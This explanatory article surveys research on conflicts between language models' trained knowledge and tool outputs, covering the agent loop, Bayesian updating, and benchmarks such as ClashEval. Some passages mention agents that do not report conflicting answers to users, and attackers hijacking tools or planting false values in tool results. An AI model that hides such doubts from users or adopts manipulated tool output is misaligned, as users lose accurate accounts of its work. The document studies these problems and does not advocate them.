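# Conflicts Between Language Models' Prior Knowledge and Tool Outputs

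## What happens when a tool result contradicts a model's prior knowledge

A large language model retains a good deal of factual knowledge from the text it was trained on. Many products now give the model tools as well, such as web search, a program interpreter, a company database or the screen of a computer. The model then has two sources for the same answer, and they can disagree, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. They first studied it in question answering, where the second source was a passage in the prompt. They have more recently studied it in agents, systems in which a model calls tools over many steps and acts on the results.

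Suppose an online shop uses a model as its customer-service agent, and a customer wants to return a laptop bought 20 days ago. The model's training suggests a return period of 30 days, but when it looks up the shop's policy, the database gives 14. The shop owes the customer a refund only if the 30-day figure is right.

### The agent loop

The model does not query the database itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a division of labour in which the model only writes a structured request and ordinary software carries it out. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the same cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

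1. The harness, the program that surrounds the model, assembles a prompt from its instructions, a description of each tool and the user's message.
2. The model generates text from that prompt. The text is either a reply to the user or a tool call, here a request for the return period on laptops.
3. If it is a call, the harness runs it and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The harness queries the model again with the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a reply instead of a call.

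The model therefore receives the figure 14 as a little more text at the end of a long text. In Codex, the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the customer's message and any earlier reasoning about a 30-day period normally remain above the result. No step in this loop compares 14 with 30, so any weighing of the two happens while the model generates its next words. The model also can't check how the database arrived at its figure because, as Anthropic explains, it receives the description and output of an application's own tools but never the code behind them.

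### Terms and kinds of conflict

*Parametric knowledge* is what a model can produce from its trained weights, without any document or tool. The *context* is all the text and images the model has in the current run, including tool results. The *prior* is the answer the model holds before it sees the new evidence, and a *knowledge conflict* occurs when the prior and the context support different answers to the same question. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses "belief" for the probability a model gives when asked for it, and makes no claim about an inner state behind the number. This section uses "holds" in the same limited sense.

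In the shop example, the prior comes from parametric knowledge. It can also come from the model's own earlier reasoning. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a model had to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The model reasoned its way to 18, and its program returned 17, but the model still answered 18. The program was right. With u = x², the squared distance is u²/4 − 8u + 81, which has a minimum of 17 at u = 16.

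The standard classification comes from a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, which distinguishes three types:

- Context against memory: something in the prompt contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. The 14 and the 30 are an example.
- Context against context: two items in the prompt contradict each other, as when the database returns 14 and the shop's help page gives 21.
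- Memory against memory: the model gives different answers to differently worded versions of one question, because its training data were inconsistent or because a later edit to its weights left old knowledge in place.

The survey traces the first type to two main causes. The model's weights stay fixed while the world changes, and misinformation can enter through the web pages a search retrieves or through the user's messages. The memory-against-memory type has received far less attention. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) identifies only two notable earlier studies of it.

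This scheme doesn't fit agents perfectly. The reasoning that led to 18 was already in the context when 17 arrived, so strictly speaking, the conflict was context against context, even though the mistake came from the model itself. Similarly, *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies conflicts between an agent's memory store and its written procedures as context against context, because both reach the model as text.

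*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) proposes conflict between tool and memory as a fourth type. Part of the paper's argument is that tool output stays outside the text the model processes unless someone feeds it back in, but the OpenAI and Anthropic loops do this at every call. A tool result is therefore context, and the conflict in the shop example belongs to the first type. A tool result does differ from a passage in a prompt, because the model wrote the call that produced it and may have written it badly.

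### The two errors

When a tool result contradicts the prior, either side may be wrong, and the model can go either way.

| | Model uses the tool's value | Model keeps its prior |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool result is correct** | The tool corrects the model | *Discarding a correct result* |
| **Tool result is false** | *Adopting a false result* | The model avoids the false value, and is right if its prior was |

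Both errors are common. In the mathematics study by Xu and colleagues, models had discarded a correct tool result in at least 15% of their wrong answers, for every combination of four models and four test sets. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested for the opposite error by planting plausible false values in tool results. On questions that the 14 models could answer correctly without a tool, their final answers used the planted value 56% of the time with web search and 34% with a code executor. These figures are weak evidence of which error is more common in ordinary use, because the first study examined models' failures and the second planted the false values.

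A fixed rule would prevent one kind of error but allow the other. If a model always follows the tool, it repeats every outdated database row and can be misled by anyone able to tamper with the source. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was early to raise the possibility that attackers could hijack a third-party tool. Always keeping its prior would instead make the call useless and leave the model unaware of anything that has changed since its training.

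In a test by Cheng and colleagues, the better rule depended on the model, and both rules failed often. They put the same questions to models twice, once allowing only memory and once only tools. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave different answers on 14.1% of questions. That total includes 7.2% where the tool-based answer was right, 2.7% where the answer from memory was right, and 4.2% where neither was. "Always trust the tool" would thus have settled about half of these conflicts correctly, and "always trust yourself" about a fifth. When Qwen-2.5 72B's two answers conflicted, memory was right more often (11.6% of all questions, against 8.3% for the tool-based answer). These figures are only a rough guide, because the models are old and a wrong tool-based answer may reflect a badly written call rather than a bad tool.

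Some errors after a tool call fall outside the table. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a multiple-choice question on the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. The model first assigned 99% probability to the correct option, which accepted both 98,770 and the equivalent expression C(85,3). Python confirmed that the two were equal, in agreement with the model's prior, but the model then switched to an incorrect option that listed only the number.

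### The Bayesian standard

Bayes' rule is the usual standard for how far a tool result should change a model's beliefs, and Atwell and colleagues apply it to the probabilities that language models report. The rule combines the prior probability of each answer with the probability of seeing the evidence if that answer were true, to give the posterior, the probability each answer should have afterwards.

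Let A be "30 days" and B "14 days", and suppose no other answer is possible. The rule is then

P(B, given that the tool returns B) = P(tool returns B if B is true) × P(B) ÷ [P(tool returns B if B is true) × P(B) + P(tool returns B if A is true) × P(A)]

Suppose a model is 95% sure that the answer is A rather than B, but a database that is right 99% of the time returns B. The posterior probability of B is 0.99 × 0.05 ÷ (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95), or about 84%, so the model should switch to B.

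Out of 10,000 situations like this one, A is true in 9,500 and B in 500. The database returns B correctly in 495 of the 500, and wrongly in 95 of the 9,500. So it returns B in 590 cases, and B is true in 495 of them.

If the database is right only 90% of the time, it returns B correctly in 450 cases and wrongly in 950, so B is true in 450 out of 1,400, or about 32%. The model should still answer 30 days, but its confidence in that answer should fall from 95% to about 68%. When there are only two possible answers, the model should switch to the tool's answer once the tool's accuracy exceeds the model's prior confidence.

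Zhao and colleagues derive a similar threshold using log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in favour of an answer. If η is the log-odds of the correct answer before the tool call and ν is the log-odds that the tool's evidence supports, the revised value is η + λ(ν − η), where λ, between 0 and 1, is the "authority" the model gives the tool. They prove that the best λ is zero whenever η is at least as large as the support the tool is expected to give. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, a tool that does better than chance always changes the probability somewhat. Both thresholds are hard to use in practice because the tool's accuracy is rarely available to an agent during a task, let alone the correct answer.

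The worked example rests on several assumptions, and relaxing any of them can reverse the verdict.

The first is that the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers it holds at 95% are right 95% of the time. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites findings that models mostly state confidence between 80% and 100%, and points out that supporting evidence cannot raise a prior reported as 100%. Suppose the model reports 95% but is right only 70% of the time in such cases. The database with 90% accuracy should then bring the probability of B to 79% instead of 32%, and the model would be wrong to keep its answer of 30 days. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that multi-agent systems should follow Bayes' rule, recommends checking self-reported confidence against actual outcomes before relying on it.

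The example also assumes that the tool's accuracy is known. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) argues that a statement has no correct Bayesian weight without a model of its source, and that accepting it outright amounts to treating the source as infallible. Even when a prompt states the accuracy, small models respond too weakly to it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave two models, each with a few billion parameters, a suggested answer and the stated accuracy of its source. Raising that accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the log-odds of the suggested answer, but it added 1.46 in one model and 0.40 in the other.

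The shop example also allows only two answers. Guo and colleagues used questions with four options and assumed that a mistaken source picks evenly among the three wrong ones, so it gives any particular wrong answer only a third as often as it would with two options. Under that assumption, if the model's 5% of doubt is all on B, the tool with 90% accuracy raises the probability of B to 59%, and the model should switch. A lookup that can return any number would strengthen this effect if its errors were spread evenly, but in practice an outdated policy or the figure for another product is a much more likely mistake than a random number.

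Finally, the example treats the tool's errors as independent of the model's. If two unrelated databases, each 90% accurate, both returned 14, the posterior for B would be 81%. If the agent instead queried one database twice and got the same stored row, the posterior would stay at 32%. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) states formally that a report that only relays earlier evidence should leave the probability unchanged. Code that the model wrote itself is a difficult case because the same misunderstanding of the question can affect both the reasoning and the program.

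For current models, the arithmetic is easier than estimating the probabilities that go into it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that models violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning first, and that reasoning removes most of the error, with nearly exact results over ten pieces of evidence. An agent in the shop would still have to estimate the 95% and the 99% itself.

### Why the problem is sharper for agents

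In question answering, a wrong belief produces a wrong answer that a person can read and doubt, but an agent acts on the belief. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, and Anthropic lists sending an email and updating a record among the uses of tools. The shop's agent might refuse the refund and enter "outside return period" in the customer's file. The next agent to open that file would receive the note as a tool result, with no indication that it was originally a guess.

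Tool results are also often newer than the training data, or were never public. Anthropic recommends tools for current prices, today's weather and the contents of a database, and advises against them where the model can answer from training alone. Developers who follow this advice will mostly use tools where the model's own knowledge is weakest, so the model should usually defer to the tool result. But a model may be just as sure of an outdated figure as of a current one. On these topics it also has less knowledge to check a false result against. With web search, Yang and colleagues found that models adopted planted false values more often for fast-changing facts than for facts that never change.

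An agent can make another call to check an independent source. At 84%, and even more so at 32%, this may help more than any rule for choosing between the answers. If no such source exists, the agent can tell the user about the discrepancy. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) see little incentive for agents to report a conflict, because most evaluations score only the final answer. In their tests of four agent systems, the competing answers tended to appear in the first tenth of a run, and in several systems the agent neither followed up nor mentioned the doubt at the end.

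## How researchers create and measure conflicts

In most experiments on knowledge conflicts, a researcher first asks a model a question closed-book, meaning without any document or tool, and records the answer. The researcher then repeats the question with a passage or tool result that supports a different answer, and checks whether the model's final answer matches its first answer, the supplied one or neither. In the shop example, the model would first give a return period from memory, then answer again with the database's 14 days in its context.

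When a model adopts a false answer from a tool, researchers need its closed-book answer, the one it gives without the tool output, to tell whether it gave up a prior or never had one. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked GPT-5.1 about 1,825 events that predate its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. When they added a news-style passage with a false answer, GPT-5.1 adopted that answer on 42.7% of the questions. The rate was 33.1% on the 1,422 questions it had answered correctly without the passage, and 76.4% on the other 403. For events after the cutoff, the rate was 92.0%, but GPT-5.1 could answer only 4.6% of those questions without a passage, so it rarely had a correct prior to give up.

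Some studies don't distinguish between a model that holds a contrary answer and one that has no answer. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) counts a question as a conflict whenever the model fails to give the true answer closed-book, so a model that replies "I don't know" would count as having a conflict.

### Ways of making the evidence

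In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took real passages that answered a question and replaced every mention of the answer with a different one. For example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a sentence about the United States declaring war in 1917. The substitute was usually a random answer of the same type (person, date, number, organisation or place) from the same dataset. A deliberately absurd version used the wrong type, such as a date in place of a person. Human graders found 84% of the passages with same-type swaps fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, so some edited passages may have looked suspicious because of their wording rather than the changed fact.

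The team kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the unedited passage. On the edited passages they counted p_o, the share of answers that matched the original, and p_s, the share that matched the substitute. The memorization ratio is

M_R = p_o ÷ (p_o + p_s)

The ratio ignores answers that match neither the original nor the substitute. If a model gives the original answer on 10 questions out of 100, the substitute on 10 and something else on 80, its ratio is 50%, the same as for a model that gives each answer on 50 questions. The models in the study gave a third answer on a large share of questions. The filter is also weaker than a closed-book test, because a model can copy an answer from a passage without knowing it. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that a low ratio may partly reflect questions whose original answer the model never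 knew.

The results are now mostly of historical interest. Longpre and colleagues trained T5, an early Google language model, to answer questions from a single retrieved passage. It gave its original answer rather than the one in the edited passage in up to 20% of cases after training on Natural Questions, a general question set, and in up to 75% after training on questions about news. On questions similar to the training set, this ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest model to at least 50% in the largest, which had 11 billion parameters. Much of this behavior came from the training set-up, since the model ignored passages more when fewer of its training passages had contained the answer. Adding edited passages to the training data cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found ratios below 3.6% on Natural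 Questions for a model trained on several passages at a time, with a retriever that reliably found the answer.

Longpre and colleagues counted it as a failure when a model returned to the original answer, because they wanted models to read the passage. But the United States did fight Germany, so if the passage had been a tool result, a model that answered "Germany" would have avoided repeating a false value.

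Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, tested the opposite case, in which the model is wrong and the document is right. Their procedure has three stages:

1. The model answers questions from six public datasets closed-book.
2. The researchers remove every question it got right, along with answers that the document doesn't actually contradict, such as one that is merely too broad. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, got 7,219 of 12,836 Natural Questions items wrong, and 6,916 of them remained as conflicts.
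3. The model answers the remaining questions again, this time with a real document that contains the correct answer.

The open models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, and GPT-3.5 did so in 3.5% on average. Some of the other answers were also wrong. Llama 2 7B gave the right answer 77% of the time and a new wrong one 21% of the time. The 21% figure probably overstates the errors, because when the team checked 100 such answers from a larger model by hand, 42 only had the wrong format and 23 were correct.

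Models were more likely to keep a wrong answer when it also appeared in the document. For example, one question asked for the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. Without the document, the model had answered Beyoncé. The document named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. Across the six datasets, the wrong answer's presence in the document raised the chance that the model kept it by 4 to 11 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and by 2 to 21 points for GPT-3.5.

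Two interventions suggest that models keep a wrong answer partly because it appears in the text they are given. When the researchers masked it in the document, models kept it at most 2.9 points less often, but they seldom gave more correct answers. When the researchers added it to the prompt under the label "Unrelated text", Llama 2 7B kept it 12.0% of the time on one dataset, up from 0.4%. Such wrong answers are common on real web pages, which often give old facts alongside current ones. For questions whose answers change over time, 23% to 34% of the source pages contained the model's closed-book answer, and about half of those answers were wrong.

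Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models rarely ignore real documents, but their results are not directly comparable with those from 2021. They tested newer models, and on questions those models had got wrong, where the prior may have been little more than a guess. Their results also depended on scoring. When they dropped their filters and required answers to match the reference word for word, the rate of keeping the prior on Natural Questions rose from under 2% to 7.3%, because correct answers that were worded differently were now counted as errors caused by keeping the prior.

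Many later studies, including the one by Lai and Huang, have a language model write the false passage from scratch. Lai and Huang also give each question a true passage and one that lacks the answer. The true passage is an important control, because a model that rejected every passage would never adopt a false answer but would also fail to use correct ones. Evidence can also be false because it is old. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, uses passages that were true as of their date, including real past versions of Wikipedia articles. These passages resemble an outdated database row more closely than an invented name does.

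### Disagreement between tools and memory

Cheng and colleagues applied the idea to tools. They define a tool-memory conflict as

f(q) ≠ f(q; T)

where f(q) is the model's answer to question q from memory and f(q; T) is its answer with the set of tools T. They compared the memory-only and tool-only runs described earlier, leaving out responses that broke the instruction. The questions came from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science, and three mathematics sets (GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024).

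| Model | Answers differ (% of questions) | ...and the tool-based answer is right | ...and the tool-based answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3 | 6.2 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 26.9 | 8.3 | 18.6 |
| Watt 8B | 48.6 | 4.8 | 43.8 |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4 | 5.6 | 69.8 |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 83.2 | 1.2 | 82.1 |

The paper gives the average conflict rate as 49.8%, but the simple mean of the seven rates in its table is 39.9%.

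Neither figure measures how often a model discards correct results. The two answers come from separate runs, so the model never had to choose between them. The three smallest models also seldom produced a correct tool-based answer when their two answers differed, so they had few to discard. Groq-Llama-3 8B has the highest conflict rate in the table, yet it could have discarded a correct tool-based answer on at most 1.2% of questions. Its main problem was getting a correct answer from its tools. Some of the disagreement may also arise because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs.

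In a follow-up, Cheng and colleagues came closer to measuring discarding by showing each model its two answers and asking it to resolve the conflict. They describe "memory bias" as the probability that the model uses its memory when the tool-based answer is correct, and report 41.9% for GPT-4o. By that description, GPT-4o would have discarded a correct answer on about 3% of all questions (41.9% of 7.2%). But the 41.9% is hard to interpret because the printed formula doesn't match the description. The formula calculates how often the memory-based answer is wrong among cases where it is already known to be wrong, which would always be 100%.

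The paper also makes its argument that tool output stays outside the model's text in more technical terms, saying that tool results "bypass the attention mechanism unless explicitly reintroduced". Attention is the operation through which a model draws on earlier text as it generates the next word. The agent loop already reintroduces tool results at every call. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a chat template assigns a role, such as system or user, to all information passed to a model and turns it into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model reads. The template in *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) places tool results between tags inside user messages, and *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) puts them after the marker "TOOL:". Attention operates on these tokens as it does on any others.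 The model could not use a tool result that the harness left out of the sequence.

How false content is labeled can affect whether a model adopts it. Yang and colleagues presented the same false content as a tool result, as information from the user, and under a heading that marked it as context. Models adopted false summaries at similar rates in all three forms, but adopted false code output much more often when it arrived as a tool result. Since the text is in the model's input in every case, this difference reflects how the model responds to the presentation, and explaining it does not require a separate mechanism that bypasses attention.

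### Adoption rate and override rate

Yang and colleagues use two measures of how often a model accepts a false tool result. The *adoption rate* is the share of runs with a planted false value in which the model's final answer uses that value. The *override rate* is the adoption rate on questions the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three runs.

Suppose a researcher plants a false value for each of ten questions and runs an agent once on each:

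| Questions | Correct without the tool? | Did the agent see the planted value? | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Yes | Yes | Planted value |
| 3, 4 | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | A different wrong value |
| 6 | Yes | No, it never called the tool | Correct |
| 7, 8, 9 | No | Yes | Planted value |
| 10 | No | Yes | A different wrong value |

Both measures exclude question 6 because the agent didn't see the planted value there. It used the planted value on five of the other nine questions, so the adoption rate is 5/9, or 56%. The agent could answer questions 1 to 5 correctly by itself, and it used the planted value on two of them, so the override rate is 2/5, or 40%. On the same five questions, the memorization ratio would be 2/(2 + 2), or 50%, because it excludes question 5.

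The gap between the adoption rate and the override rate depends partly on how much the model knows. The override rates from Yang and colleagues, given in the previous section, were 56% for web search and 34% for the code executor. The matching adoption rates were 68% and 36%. The gap was wider for web search, where models answered 55% of questions correctly without the tool, than for the code executor's arithmetic problems, where they answered 85% correctly.

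Neither rate measures how often the agent rejects a correct tool result, because every planted value is false. To measure that, the researcher would have to rerun questions 7 to 10 with a working tool. If the tool returned the right value on all four and the agent kept its earlier wrong answer on one, the agent would have rejected a correct result in 25% of those cases.

### What planted conflicts cannot show about deployed tools

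An override rate of 40% does not measure how often a deployed agent will be wrong, because that also depends on how often its tool is wrong. An agent that usually follows its tool will do well if the tool returns a false value once in a thousand calls, but will often be wrong if the tool is wrong a third of the time. In an experiment, the researcher sets this error rate, so the results don't show how reliable a real tool is. Figures from real search suggest that neither the model nor the tool should be trusted automatically. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites a study with a commercial search engine in which about 70% of retrieved passages lacked the answer. When the model and the search results conflicted, the model was right 47.4% of the time.

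Planted conflicts are also a poor guide to how often conflicts arise in practice. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović et al., 2024) compared two synthetic datasets with 5,490 pairs of real claims and evidence, most of it from web searches. Llama 3.1 8B's closed-book verdict conflicted with 97% of the supporting evidence in one synthetic set, 71% of the refuting evidence in the other, and 58% of the supporting evidence in the real set. The 58% figure doesn't support the summary of this work in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), which is that conflicts are rare in retrieved data. The figure also covers only evidence with a clear stance, and half of the retrieved texts had no clear stance or too little information to settle the claim. The claims came from fact-checking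 sites, which choose disputed statements, so the rate for a shop's database could be very different.

The evidence in experiments also differs in form from what a deployed agent sees. Lai and Huang show a model one passage with no named source, while a deployed agent may know which database it queried and can query another. Hagström and colleagues found that synthetic evidence often pushed models away from the answer it supported, but real evidence rarely did. No single property of the real texts, such as length or similarity to the claim, explained much about how models used them.

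Most of these experiments also give the model the conflicting evidence. *BlindToChange* (2026) points out that an agent without the update must first suspect that its knowledge is out of date and then search for the change. An agent that trusts its 30-day figure may never query the shop's database, and that case, like question 6 in the example, would not count towards either rate.

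## How confidence in the prior and plausibility of the evidence decide the outcome

In Lai and Huang's test, GPT-5.1 adopted the false passages on about a third of the questions it could answer by itself. The model's confidence in its prior helps predict which questions those will be, as does how far the value in the evidence is from any value the model treats as plausible.

### Reading confidence from token probabilities

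Before generating each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers usually measure the model's confidence in an answer by the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If a model writes "30 days" as two tokens with probabilities 0.4 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so many studies use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.6 here.

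Neither number is the probability that the answer is correct. A model may be certain that the capital of France is Paris and still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and taking the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly. They suggest this is because a base model with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy could predict its training text better by lowering that confidence, and training tends to make such easy improvements.

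Most products use models that have been trained further, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and may not penalize excess confidence. Many of these models were overconfident. Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration in mathematics, even in base models, because a model usually can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach. For models trained with reinforcement learning, *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that confidence becomes informative only after the model has committed to a line of reasoning. Asking the model to state its confidence may help. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probability after instruction training. Stated confidence still tends to be too high.

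### ClashEval

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) was the first study to systematically compare a model's token probabilities with its use of a conflicting document. The researchers used GPT-4o to write just under 1,300 questions from pages in six domains, then changed the answer in each page by graded amounts.

| Domain | Source of the pages | Questions | Changes to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
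| Drug dosages | UpToDate, a medical reference | 249 | Multiplied by 0.1 to 10 |
| News | Associated Press, March 2024 | 238 | Multiplied by 0.1 to 10 |
| Olympic records | Wikipedia | 191 | Multiplied by 0.1 to 10 |
| Years | Wikipedia | 200 | Moved by up to 100 years |
| Names | Wikipedia | 200 | Slight, significant or comical |
| Locations | Wikipedia | 200 | Slight, significant or comical |

When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document and the correct 30 mg with the original page. It answered 45 mg when the page was changed to give that dose, but stayed with 20 mg when the page was changed to 3, 12 or 300 mg.

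The main results cover cases where either the model's first answer or the document was right, but not both. The first two columns of figures below cover the cases where the model was right, and the last column covers those where the document was right.

| Model | Adopted the false value (%) | Kept its correct answer (%) | Discarded the correct value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 4.2 |
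| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9 | 20.8 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 5.7 |

The first column of figures is equivalent to an override rate. The paper also reports a "context bias" of 15.7% for Claude Opus and 30.4% for GPT-4o. These are half the rates shown here, apparently because the denominator includes both kinds of case. The paper's accuracy score is the average over the two kinds, so a model that always followed the document or always ignored it would score 50%. Llama 3 scored 50.0% and Claude Opus 74.3%.

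Token probabilities were available for three of the models. In all six domains, these models followed the document less often when their closed-book answer had a higher average token probability. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so even in the steepest case, a probability 10 percentage points higher lowered the rate of following the document by only 4.5 points.

Models also followed the document less as its value moved further from their own answer. At the same distance, Claude Opus followed wrong values about 30% less often than GPT-4o. Models are therefore most likely to accept small errors, such as 45 mg in place of 30 mg, which a person is also less likely to notice.

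The token probabilities were poorly calibrated. GPT-4o's answers had an average probability of 0.675, but only 46.7% of them were right. Llama 3's answers averaged 0.732, and only 22.8% were right. An average over tokens is higher than the probability of the whole answer, which may explain part of this gap. But GPT-4o's average probability was almost the same for news (0.469) as for Olympic records (0.498), while its accuracy was 8.8% for news and 62.8% for Olympic records.

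Wu and colleagues then used the probabilities to choose between the answer given without the document (closed-book) and the answer given with it. The simple version keeps the answer with the higher average token probability, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. But this comparison favors answers given with the document, because their probabilities cluster near the top, while closed-book probabilities spread almost evenly. The second version therefore compares percentiles. A closed-book answer at 0.80 might rank above 80% of closed-book answers, while an answer at 0.95 with the document might rank above only 30% of answers given with a document. The system would then keep the closed-book answer. This version raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.4%.

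In terms of the rates in the table, the percentile version lowered GPT-4o's adoption of false values from 61% to 21% but raised its discarding of correct values from 4% to 17%. If third answers are ignored, it reduces total errors only where the document is wrong in more than about a quarter of conflicts. The test gave equal weight to conflicts where the document was wrong and conflicts where it was right, which favored the percentile version.

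Some of the reference answers are also doubtful. One example in the paper gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for 10,000-metre speed skating, which would require a speed of over 700 km/h.

### Results from later models

Newer models still do not reliably keep their correct answers when given false evidence. *Don't Pick a Winner* tested Qwen3.5-35B, a 2026 model, on questions it could answer correctly without context, this time adding context in which the relevant database facts were false. Although the prompt allowed the model to use its own knowledge, it gave the right answer only 8.2% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B was right 12.0% of the time, but it gave a wrong answer in only about a fifth of cases and declined to answer in most of the others. These figures are not directly comparable with ClashEval's because the evidence took a different form.

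In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured confidence separately from correctness. Seven models judged claims true or false several times without evidence, and the researchers counted a model as confident about a claim if all its verdicts agreed. In all seven models, correct evidence changed wrong verdicts more often when the model had been uncertain. DeepSeek-V3, for example, corrected 67% of its uncertain errors and 41% of its confident ones. Confidence protected correct verdicts from false evidence in only five of the seven models. Qwen3-32B, one of the two exceptions, kept 51% of its confident correct verdicts and 61% of its uncertain ones.

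The same team retested a method that compares the probabilities of the two answers, as ClashEval's correction does. Its accuracy, averaged over correct and incorrect evidence, was 54% with GPT-4o-mini and 51% with both Phi-4 and Mistral-7B, where guessing gives 50%.

Other measures of uncertainty have also predicted little. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, challenged models on 12 health claims and compared the shift in each model's stance with its token-level uncertainty. They tested two indicators of uncertainty on two open models. In each model, only one indicator correlated significantly with the size of the shift, and the correlations were weak (0.18 and 0.19). All four models in the wider study moved little on clearly false claims. However, the measure divides each shift by a score of up to 16 for the strength of the challenge, so a four-point move on the seven-point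 scale can count as 0.25.

### Persuasion and susceptibility

Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. A passage might reduce the probability a model assigns to its answer from 99% to 60% without changing that answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, by Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), defines two measures that capture such shifts.

The *persuasion score* of a context c, for a question q about some entity, is

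ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × log [p(a | c, q) ÷ p(a | q)]

The sum runs over all possible answers a. The term p(a | c, q) is the probability of answer a after the model reads the context, and p(a | q) is the average of that probability over all the contexts under study. The score is zero if the context leaves the probabilities at their averages, and it grows as the context moves them away from those averages.

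The *susceptibility score* of the question is the average persuasion score, weighted by how common each context is:

χ(q) = Σ꜀ p(c) × ψ(c, q)

Suppose a model reads one of two equally common documents about a shop. One gives a return period of 14 days and the other 30 days, and the model considers no other answers.

| | Probability of "14 days" after the 14-day document | Probability of "14 days" after the 30-day document | Average | Susceptibility |
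|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown shop | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Well-known shop | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

For the unknown shop, the 14-day document has a persuasion score of 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or 0.37, and the 30-day document has the same score by symmetry. A model that always copied the document would have a susceptibility of ln 2, or 0.69. The scores do not show whether the context was true or whether the model moved towards the answer in the context. For the well-known shop, the 30-day document supports the model's usual answer, yet it scores slightly higher than the 14-day document (0.04 compared with 0.03).

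Du and colleagues applied the scores to Pythia, a family of open models whose training text is public. They used 122 types of fact, such as a country's official language, with 50 real and 50 invented entities for each. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 types with open questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed no significant difference, possibly because it had learned too little about the real entities.

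The team also counted how often each entity appeared within 50 words of its answer in the training text. Susceptibility tended to be lower for more frequent pairs, but the rank correlation was only −0.23. It was rarely high for very common facts, but could be high or low for rare ones. The scores are approximate because the team looked only at the first token of each answer, and two answers can begin with the same token.

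### How often a fact occurs in training

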